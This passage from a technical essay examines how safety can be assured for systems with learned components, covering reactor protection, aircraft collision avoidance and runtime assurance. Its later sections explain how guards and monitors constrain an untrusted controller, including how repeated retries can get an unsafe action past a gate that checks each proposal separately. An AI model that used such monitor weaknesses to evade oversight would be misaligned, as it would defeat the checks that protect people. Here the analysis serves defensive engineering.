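The limit also applies only while the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, that the resulting harm has no upper bound, and that engineers can gain confidence in the fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so engineers have even less reason to assume the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

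After a failure and a fix, it is natural to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious method from Littlewood and Wright, who keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix achieved nothing. If the goal is at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands and the failure comes on the 500th demand, starting again takes about 3,500 demands in total, while keeping the failure in the count takes about 4,700. On the 95 per cent limit, though, starting again requires more demands in total if the failure comes after roughly the 1,750th.

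*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that when a separate safety subsystem protects a vehicle from its learned driving software, changes to that software alter the set of failures the subsystem has to tolerate. Retraining the driving software can therefore weaken the evidence for the safety subsystem, and engineers may need to test the subsystem again even if it hasn't changed.

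Distribution shift similarly weakens the evidence from testing, even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a model passes 30,000 demands, of which 300 involve a new type of fuel. The upper limit on its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 overall, but 1 in 100 for the new fuel. If the plant then changes its fuel so that half of all demands involve the new type, the overall limit rises to about 1 in 200, 50 times the original.

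The old evidence still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to an area with fewer adverse scenarios (9 per cent, compared with 14 per cent before). After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, an assessor's worst-case confidence is 84.4 per cent if she has no record from the old area, and about 89.9 per cent if she has 1,000 failure-free scenarios from it. Further evidence from the old area adds very little, because her confidence is then limited by her starting beliefs about the vehicle and about how the two areas compare.

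### Prior confidence that a design has no faults

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is very confident in a system after a short test must have been confident in it before the test. In one of their examples, the test lasts only 1,000 hours. To give the system a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure after that test, an observer must have given it a 46 per cent chance beforehand.

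Conservative Bayesian inference makes that starting confidence explicit. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, begin with assessors who study the design and its development and judge how likely it is that the software contains no dangerous fault. Call that probability P. Software with no such fault never fails dangerously, however long it runs. The remaining probability, 1 − P, covers faulty software that fails on each demand with an unknown probability q. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of surviving m more:

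R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the assessors use whichever value makes R smallest. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a high q would have shown up in the test and one with a tiny q would rarely matter afterwards. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other belief about faulty software gives a lower R for the same P.

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this method when they write that, with 95 per cent prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. With P at 0.95 and m at 10n, the worst q is about 0.24/n. A fault of that size would pass the test 78 per cent of the time but then cause a failure during the next 10n demands about 91 per cent of the time. R comes to 96.4 per cent. For an observer with no prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only 1 in 11.

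But most of that 96.4 per cent comes from P. Before the test, the software already had at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving, and the test added 1.4 percentage points. If P is only 0.5, R is about 60 per cent. The tenfold extension is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that the design has no faults.

The estimate depends heavily on using the worst case for q. If the assessors instead treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 demands after 10,000 clean ones is about 1 in 200,000, compared with 3.6 per cent in the worst case. Treating all values as equally likely seems cautious, because it implies that faulty software fails on half of its demands on average. But faults that fail that often would have shown up at once, so under this assumption a clean test counts too strongly against the software being faulty.

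P itself is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the developer's past products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent would take 18 successes in a row, and Strigini and Povyakalo admit that no one can be certain a past product was free of faults. A single failure also reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero, which they regard as a strength because engineers who see such a failure in a critical product normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

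Learned components make P even harder to justify, since few people would claim that a large network has no dangerous faults. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adapts the method to require only confidence that the failure probability is at most some small value. This claim is more reasonable, but it still needs support from outside the test. Bloomfield and Rushby think black-box methods, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, give "very low confidence".

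### Bootstrapping from early use

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that certifiers of a new aircraft type initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet, rather than in a billion hours of flight. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports confidence in a longer period with more aircraft, and so on, in a process called bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the first year involves 10⁵ flying hours, so 10⁴ hours of testing is enough. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini contend that bootstrapping is the first scientific explanation of why aircraft software certification works. The 2014 paper proposes experiments to check this but reports no results.

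In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply the idea to self-driving vehicles. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period.

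The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, because a company that starts this way has no good reason to think its first vehicles are safe and finds out whether they are by exposing the public to them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the design. His objection may be broader, since he has also argued that starting from a belief that a system is "probably perfect" puts road users at undue risk.

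Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face more risk, but argue that the risk is tolerable at every stage and that operators use later experience to reduce their estimate of it. With P at 0.95, the chance of a failure at any point in the fleet's life never exceeds 5 per cent, but by the formula for R, the first users can bear a much higher hourly risk than later ones. The worst-case chance of a failure in the first 10⁵ hours is 3.6 per cent, an average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the aviation target. If that stage passes without a failure and the next is eleven times longer, the worst-case hourly rate then falls to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸.

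The reply seems adequate for an airliner, if P is well founded and a regulator will ground the fleet when something goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety even if the fleet keeps flying. The reply is weaker for a frequently retrained driving system on public roads, because each update raises doubts about the accumulated record and pedestrians have not agreed to take part.

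### Millions of simulated cases

Developers of a learned surrogate cannot run a reactor through millions of emergencies, but they can compare the surrogate with the simulator it imitates on ten million cases. If they find no dangerous disagreement, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such disagreement is 3 in 10 million. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can establish extremely low failure rates for slow systems. They calculate that engineers could test a system to the aviation target in 16 days if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second.

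The limit, however, applies only to disagreement with the simulator and leaves out the simulator's own errors:

P(surrogate dangerously wrong) ≤ P(surrogate departs from simulator) + P(simulator dangerously wrong)

Suppose engineers have compared the simulator with 300 independent experiments and found no dangerous error. The limit on the last term is then 1 per cent. The total stays at about 1 per cent whether they simulate ten million cases or ten billion. Only more experiments, or a better understanding of the physics, would reduce it.

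The choice of simulated cases also matters. If only 1 in 10,000 is near the trip point, where the surrogate's output determines what happens, ten million cases include 1,000 of these and the limit for them is 0.3 per cent. Developers can correct this by sampling that region more heavily, which is an advantage of simulation over waiting for events at a plant.

The developers' answer is strongest when the surrogate replaces a simulation that a regulator has already accepted for the same job. The plant is already exposed to the simulator's errors, so testing only has to establish how much error the surrogate adds, and simulated tests measure that well. The answer is much weaker if the surrogate can cancel a trip ordered by a rule that does not depend on the simulator, because the simulator's errors could then defeat a protection that they could not previously affect.

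### The same arithmetic for simple rules

The formula does not depend on how a system works. An equation with three constants and a network with a million weights each need about 3,000 demands without a failure to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Testing could support that claim for a learned model, as long as nobody retrained it and its conditions of use stayed the same. Much stronger claims need other evidence, whatever the design. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 that barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

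A simple rule's advantage must therefore come from what engineers can learn by examining it, and examination can fail too. The McGuire fault affected only the hottest water, so no number of successful trips at lower temperatures would have revealed it. An assessor might reasonably have given the circuit a P of 0.95 and been wrong. But engineers could also have used the equation to decide what to check. They could have fed the circuit a signal for 610°F and seen that the limit did not fall. Engineers testing an opaque network have no such equation to help them choose which input to try.

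## Combining a complex predictor with a simple, verified one

Engineers can sometimes combine a complex system that they can mostly only test with a simple one that they can examine in full, as at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. The secondary system is much simpler and is hard-wired, with no software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own. Each contains four redundant sets of equipment, and two of the four must signal for an action before the system takes it, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992).

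*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that nobody thought it plausible to claim the primary system's software had no faults. The system had to meet a weaker requirement, a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was simple enough that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case.

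### Why the two failure probabilities do not multiply

Experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers cannot assume two such systems, or channels, will fail independently. The usual explanation is that some demands are hard for any design. Two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands may therefore fail together more often than the 1 in a million that independence would imply.

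For example, suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on one in ten of those and on no others. Each channel still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. But they fail together on 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller captured this in a model published in 1989:

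P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here pfd is a channel's probability of failure on demand. The difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B give the probability that each kind of channel fails on a particular demand, and their covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.000099, which is almost all of the joint failure probability. If the demands that were hard for A tended to be easy for B, the covariance would be negative, and the pair would fail together less often than two independent channels. Designers try to lower the covariance by making the channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, but they can rarely estimate it for a particular pair.

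### A bound for a channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. They call a channel perfect if it contains no dangerous fault, the same property that conservative Bayesian inference starts from, and they give channel B a probability p_B of being imperfect. Channel A is the complex one and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. They then prove that the system fails on a random demand with probability at most p_A × p_B. The proof has four steps:

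1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's design either contains a fault or does not, whatever demand comes next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing more about whether A will fail on that demand. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of both is p_A × p_B.

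If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or 1 failure in 100,000 demands. Hard demands do not affect the bound because step 3 already assumes the greatest possible overlap between the channels' failures.

The bound is an average over what B might turn out to be. The plant has only one B, so the pair has a 99 per cent chance of never failing and a 1 per cent chance of failing up to once in every 1,000 demands.

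The bound is also only as trustworthy as the evidence for p_B. That evidence can include a formal specification, a proof that the design meets it, and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

One experiment suggests that the benefit of adding B depends heavily on B being exceptionally simple and carefully built. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) notes that only six of 27 separately written versions of a program had no failures in extensive testing. If B were an ordinary program from that population, p_B would be about 0.78, and the bound would be barely better than for A alone.

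B must also cover the same demands as A. A minister told Parliament that Sizewell B's software system would protect against all faults, but its secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). For the remaining faults, the software would be the only protection. If those faults made up 1 per cent of demands and the software failed on 1 in 1,000 of them, they would add another 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure per demand, doubling the total.

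### Doubts that affect both channels

The proof treats p_A and p_B as known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs can depend on each other even though the events in step 4 are independent. If she sees A fail in testing, she may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and become less confident in B.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood them badly, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages.

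Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some fault common to both channels makes the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's average estimates, assuming there is no such common fault. Littlewood and Rushby set C at 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They think the true probability of a common fault might be as low as 10⁻⁷, but use the larger figure to allow for any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

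As the channels improve, C soon makes up most of the total. If engineers reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall a thousandfold to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only halve. Yet Zhao and colleagues report a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety systems of the UK EPR, a reactor proposed for Britain. Littlewood and Rushby say such a gap could mean either that claims this strong deserve scepticism or that C is too crude a way to represent dependence. Both could be true, but the second is a reason to find a better method and doesn't support the claim.

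Zhao and colleagues also replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a probability of failure on demand no greater than some tiny value ε. If p_B is the probability that B does not meet this standard, the bound is:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

They made this change because tests cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a billion demands. With the limited starting beliefs that assessors can usually justify, successful tests raise worst-case confidence in quasi-perfection but not in perfection, however many tests there are. In one illustrative calculation with ε at one in a million, the upper limit on p_B falls from 10 per cent after one demand to 2.5 per cent after 100,000, and to almost nothing after ten million.

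The bound depends strongly on the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, for which an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure over its life. But with p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², that ε raises the bound from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An ε of 10⁻⁷ would raise it by only 1 per cent.

The assessor's small remaining doubts can matter even more. In another of their examples, ε is 10⁻⁷, and she is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and equally confident that p_B is below 10⁻². Her worst-case average for the system is still 5 per cent, because both values could be 1 in the remaining cases. If she is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 10⁻¹, the figure falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

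### When the complex channel must agree

The results so far depend on either channel being able to act alone. Suppose instead that the reactor trips only if A agrees, so that A can in effect cancel B's trips. The system then fails whenever A fails, whatever B does:

P(system fails) ≥ p_A

With the same two channels, the failure probability is now at least 10⁻³, a hundred times the earlier bound. Even a perfect B could not lower this minimum. To return to 10⁻⁵, engineers would need evidence that A alone fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. That would take about 300,000 tests without failure, compared with 3,000 for the original claim about A.

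The difference is greatest when A is a learned model whose failure rate is unknown. If either channel can act alone, the system's failure probability is at most p_B, or 1 in 100, even if p_A is 1, leaving aside common faults. Adding the model cannot cause an omission that B alone would have prevented. If the model must agree before the system acts, there is no useful bound on the failure probability.

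Littlewood and Rushby describe how an arrangement of this second kind failed on an Airbus A340. In February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, two of the aircraft's four engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two complex computers managed the transfers between tanks. The one in control had been judged the healthier, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A simpler device independently monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both complex computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

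Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers gave the complex computers precedence to avoid false alarms, since those computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more accurately. If so, the designers treated greater accuracy as a reason to let one system override another. The investigators recommended that the simpler device should always be able to trigger a low-fuel warning. A false warning would have done little harm, because the pilots would only have had to check the fuel system.

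### The cost of letting either channel act

If either channel can act alone, either can also act needlessly, so failures of commission become more common. Littlewood and Rushby add this cost to their analysis:

risk per year ≤ c₁ × d × (C + P_A × P_B) + c_A × F_A + c_B × F_B × P_B2

Here d is the number of demands a year and c₁ is the harm from a missed one. F_A is how often A acts needlessly each year, and c_A is the harm each time. P_B2 is the probability that B has a fault of this kind, F_B is how often it would then act needlessly, and c_B is the harm each time.

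Suppose a reactor has two demands a year. With A alone, it would miss an average of 0.002 trips a year. Adding B reduces this to about 0.00004, which is two demands at the total of 2 × 10⁻⁵ each. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault that causes one needless trip a year, adding B causes an average of 0.01 needless trips a year. B is then worth adding if a missed trip does more than about five times as much harm as a needless one. This is easily true for a reactor, but might not be for an aircraft near the ground.

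An aircraft cannot simply shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a monitored arrangement. A complex channel does the work continuously, while a simple monitor checks it and can raise an alarm. Other systems then ignore the complex channel, and another part of the aircraft takes over its job. For this arrangement:

undetected failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

needless alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B × P_B2

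F_A is now the complex channel's failure rate, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the channel and monitor share, such as sensors. If the shared parts are reliable, a P_B1 of 1 in 1,000 would greatly reduce undetected failures. The limit on needless alarms can be much stricter because a fault in the monitor alone can cause one. If a needless alarm would do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a P_B2 of about 1 in a million. A value near 1 in 1,000 might be enough if failure-free tests also show that F_B is small.

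Even a perfect monitor can do harm if it checks the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated the aircraft's real roll rates as faulty data, and the pilots lost their displays while recovering from a stall. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that monitors check properties taken from the whole system's safety case. On the A340, for example, a check on how fuel was distributed between the tanks would have given a much earlier warning than a check for low fuel, with probably few false alarms.

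This advice makes the monitor harder to design than its small size suggests. Engineers can prove that it detects a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, but no proof about the monitor can show that such a rate means the data is faulty.

### Simplex and gradual safety filters

The monitored bound includes the complex channel's failure rate, F_A, which may be unknown for a learned controller. Runtime assurance is meant to work without it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. A learned or otherwise unverified controller normally runs the system. A verified monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a verified fallback controller before it is too late to recover.

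The monitor cannot wait until the system breaks a safety rule. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. At 70 metres from a wall it has hit nothing, but a collision is already inevitable. Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule now, from the safe set, the states from which the fallback can keep obeying the rules. For the car, the safe set is:

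v² ≤ 2 × a × d

where v is speed, a is the greatest braking rate and d is the distance to the wall. The monitor has to switch before the car leaves this set, with a margin for the delay between checks.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance for a simple system. For a more complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation to check whether it would keep the system safe. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes this approach, with the pilot as the unverified controller. If the predicted recovery path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

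An abrupt switch can wear out equipment, alarm passengers or make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A method with the name "active set invariance filtering" intervenes more gradually. At each moment it chooses the safe command closest to the one the learned controller wants:

minimise ‖u_actual − u_desired‖², subject to u_actual keeping the system in the safe set

As the car approaches the limit, the filter might first reduce the car's acceleration and then brake gently, whereas a switch would apply full braking. The filter usually needs more computation than a switch, and it needs information about how each command would change the system's distance from the limit.

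Hobbs and colleagues write that a fully assured mechanism guarantees safety whatever the main controller does, but that it should not replace having some confidence in that controller. These statements are compatible because the proof applies to a mathematical model, and the guarantee is lost if the real system differs significantly from that model. Suppose such differences cause the mechanism to fail in one intervention in 10,000. It would then fail about once in 1,000 years with a controller that needs ten interventions a year, but about once every ten years with one that needs 1,000 a year.

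### Black-box Simplex and the F-16 simulations

A verified fallback can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need one because it checks the fallback's plans during operation.

At each step, the main controller proposes a command. An unverified fallback controller then adds further commands meant to leave the system permanently safe. A trusted decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last safe sequence it stored.

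In the safety proof, the system starts with a safe plan, and at each step the decision module either continues that plan or replaces it with another safe one. The system therefore always has a safe plan, however badly both controllers behave. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and the model of the system is accurate. A module could also keep the system safe by rejecting every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and neither the fallback nor the module misses a safe plan.

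The tests of this design used simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and the main controller sent each one straight towards the opposite side, so they would have collided at the centre. The fallback used neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a large table of collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu had covered two aircraft at a time, so the tests went well beyond the conditions usually studied.

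| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks directly | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The decision module kept the aircraft at least the required 1,500 feet apart in all three cases. With four aircraft, the networks were also safe without the module, but they diverted the aircraft much further than necessary. Black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths.

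These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system in simulation, but they are weaker evidence about real flight. With 15 aircraft, the margin above the limit was only half a foot, which would mean little given ordinary errors in measured position. Mehmood and colleagues included such errors in a separate study of seven simple robots, where the extra calculation took about two milliseconds. However, they describe the same kind of calculation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, and the 15 aircraft together have 240 state variables.

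Simulation speed also limits the design. The laptop used for the tests simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. When a check takes too long, the module returns to its stored plan, which keeps the system safe but leaves the main controller with less control. The design also relies on trust in the simulator and the module that runs it, rather than in the fallback. An accurate simulator of an F-16 is much harder to examine in full than the hard-wired system at Sizewell B.

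### When the guarantee survives a new model

A guard is especially useful if engineers can retrain the learned component without repeating the safety case. Tests of the guard alone cannot justify this, because retraining can make those tests weaker evidence. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint marked as a draft, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a guarantee depends only on the guard, or gate, and therefore still holds after any change to the learned component. They prove theorems but report no experiments.

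A common design, in which a gate tests each proposed action separately, fails when the model can keep retrying. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe actions. If every proposal is unsafe and the model retries until one is accepted, the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe action within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for 50. This assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate gave the same verdict on every proposal, retrying would make no difference. Even a model that is not hostile can cause this failure, since many planners retry routinely.

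Wan and colleagues have the gate choose a set of permitted actions from its own information, then accept a proposal only if it is in that set. The relevant error is now the inclusion of any unsafe action in the set. They prove that a low probability of this error is both necessary and sufficient to limit how often the gate can accept an unsafe action from an arbitrary model. An action counts as "unsafe" here if safe recovery from it is not guaranteed, so an unsafe action may not cause harm.

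To guarantee the safety of the whole system, engineers also need a sound fallback and a gate that the model cannot bypass. The probability of breaking the safety rules over the whole run is then:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the system's true state ever falls outside the range the gate considers possible. εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the gate permits an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. The bound does not include the model's own failure rate, so engineers can replace the model, even during operation, without raising the bound. A worse model leads to more refusals and more use of the fallback.

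The εₜ terms add up quickly. A gate that makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million probability of error, would accumulate 3.6 per cent of risk in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation, which makes every εₜ zero and leaves only Γ and η. Ordinary Simplex is the special case in which the gate also knows the exact state, so only η remains.

The guarantee fails if the gate skips its check whenever the model outputs high confidence, because a faulty model can do that too. Likewise, if a learned model can cancel a reactor trip triggered by the rule by classifying the core as safe, protection depends on the model again, and the safety case must be reassessed after each retraining. The model can safely narrow the set of permitted actions, because the remaining actions have already passed the check.

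The guarantee can also fail if engineers estimated Γ from the states that one model tends to visit, because a new model may visit others. The estimate has to hold for every model, as it would if it rested only on known limits to sensor error. It must also cover all the measured quantities together. If a gate tracks 13 independent quantities and has a 95 per cent range for each, all 13 true values fall within their ranges only 51 per cent of the time.

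Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every gate. Consider an action that is safe in one state but unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the gate refuses the action in the safe state, and α the probability that it permits something unsafe in the dangerous one. Let δ measure how well the available readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then:

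α + β + δ ≥ 1

The fault at McGuire kept the temperature signal from rising above about 597°F. Suppose a reactor with this fault could safely keep running at 600°F but not at 620°F, and all the other readings were the same at both temperatures. Then δ would be 0, and a gate that let the reactor run in 99 per cent of the safe cases would also let it run in at least 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. A cleverer rule or a more accurate model could not do better with the same readings.

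Engineers can still keep such a system safe by designing the plant so that it never reaches the dangerous state, permitting only actions that are safe in both states, or using the fallback whenever they cannot tell which state the plant is in. At McGuire, replacing the resistors restored the missing information. A self-driving car may need a learned perception system to distinguish a clear road from a blocked one, and that system's errors would then count towards Γ.

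## What mathematical proof can show about learned surrogates: aircraft collision avoidance

When a learned component's errors can get past the guard, engineers need evidence about the component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can get much. But the collision-avoidance networks from the simulated F-16 tests are small and have only a few inputs, so they are a good case for examining how much mathematical proof can contribute.

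These networks imitate part of ACAS X, a family of systems that detect approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre to avoid them. ACAS Xa is for large airliners and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

The older TCAS II works from rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead specify how bad each outcome is and how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation before any flight. As Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain, it does this by dynamic programming, which gives each possible piece of advice a score. In its general form, the calculation is:

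score(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (best score available in s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the advice, and s′ is a situation that might follow. The reward is negative for a collision and slightly negative for an alert.

Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and a turn costs 1. If flying straight carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision and turning reduces it to 1 in 10,000, flying straight costs 10 points on average and turning costs 2, so the system advises a turn. If those chances are instead 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, flying straight costs 0.5 points and turning costs 1.05, so the system gives no alert. The table therefore already accounts for both failures of omission and failures of commission, as the economists recommend, but its advice depends on the chosen costs and on the model of how aircraft move.

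The ACAS Xu table covers seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system can advise "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). For each of 120 million combinations of the seven quantities, the table stores a score for each of these five options, or 600 million numbers in total. That is too many for a person to read, so the table is simple only in the sense that a program can check every entry.

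### From a table to 45 networks

Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, but at more than 2 gigabytes it was still too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues estimated that 120 megabytes would be small enough. An earlier paper, *Policy Compression*, had tried a neural network as well as splitting the table into smaller ones that shared repeated parts.

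The network compressed the table far better than a readable model did. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table's advice in more than 6 per cent of entries, compared with 2.02 per cent for a 2.4-megabyte network. This is consistent with the limit on Rudin's argument, because a computed table contains no noise.

The error rate is also higher than the 2 per cent average where the advice matters most. When Julian and colleagues trained a network only to reproduce the scores, it kept just 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. They then penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advice ranked first, and the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. Some of the remaining 6 to 10 per cent would only have changed from a strong turn to a weak one. But wherever the table advises a turn and the network advises "clear of conflict", replacing the table has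 the same effect as letting the network cancel a protective action.

The single network was also 50 times slower than the table, which matters because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units (50 in the versions that other researchers later analysed). Only one network runs for each situation, so the set was slightly faster than the table.

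They compared the small networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters that included sensor errors. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation. A reversal changes the direction of a turn, and a split alert stops before the danger has passed and then starts again.

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split alert |
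|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First small networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Final small networks | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first small networks gave fewer alerts but had 25 per cent more near mid-air collisions. This was partly because a penalty in the table changed abruptly between neighbouring situations, and smooth networks reproduce such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the system calculate it separately during flight. They also trained the networks to allow for other adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight.

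With every encounter counted equally, the table had 1,472 near mid-air collisions and the final networks had 1,451. Chance could easily explain a difference of 21, unless the two systems nearly always failed in the same encounters. The networks therefore seem to have been about as safe as the table on average, but there is little evidence that they were safer. The alert rates also do not show how many alerts were unnecessary.

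### How a proof about a network works

Ten million simulations leave all the situations between them unchecked. To cover those too, engineers state a property, which is a condition that the output must meet for every input in a certain region. A program then searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If the program proves that none exists, the condition holds for every input in the region, including untested ones.

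The search is possible because these networks consist of simple parts. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two such units:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

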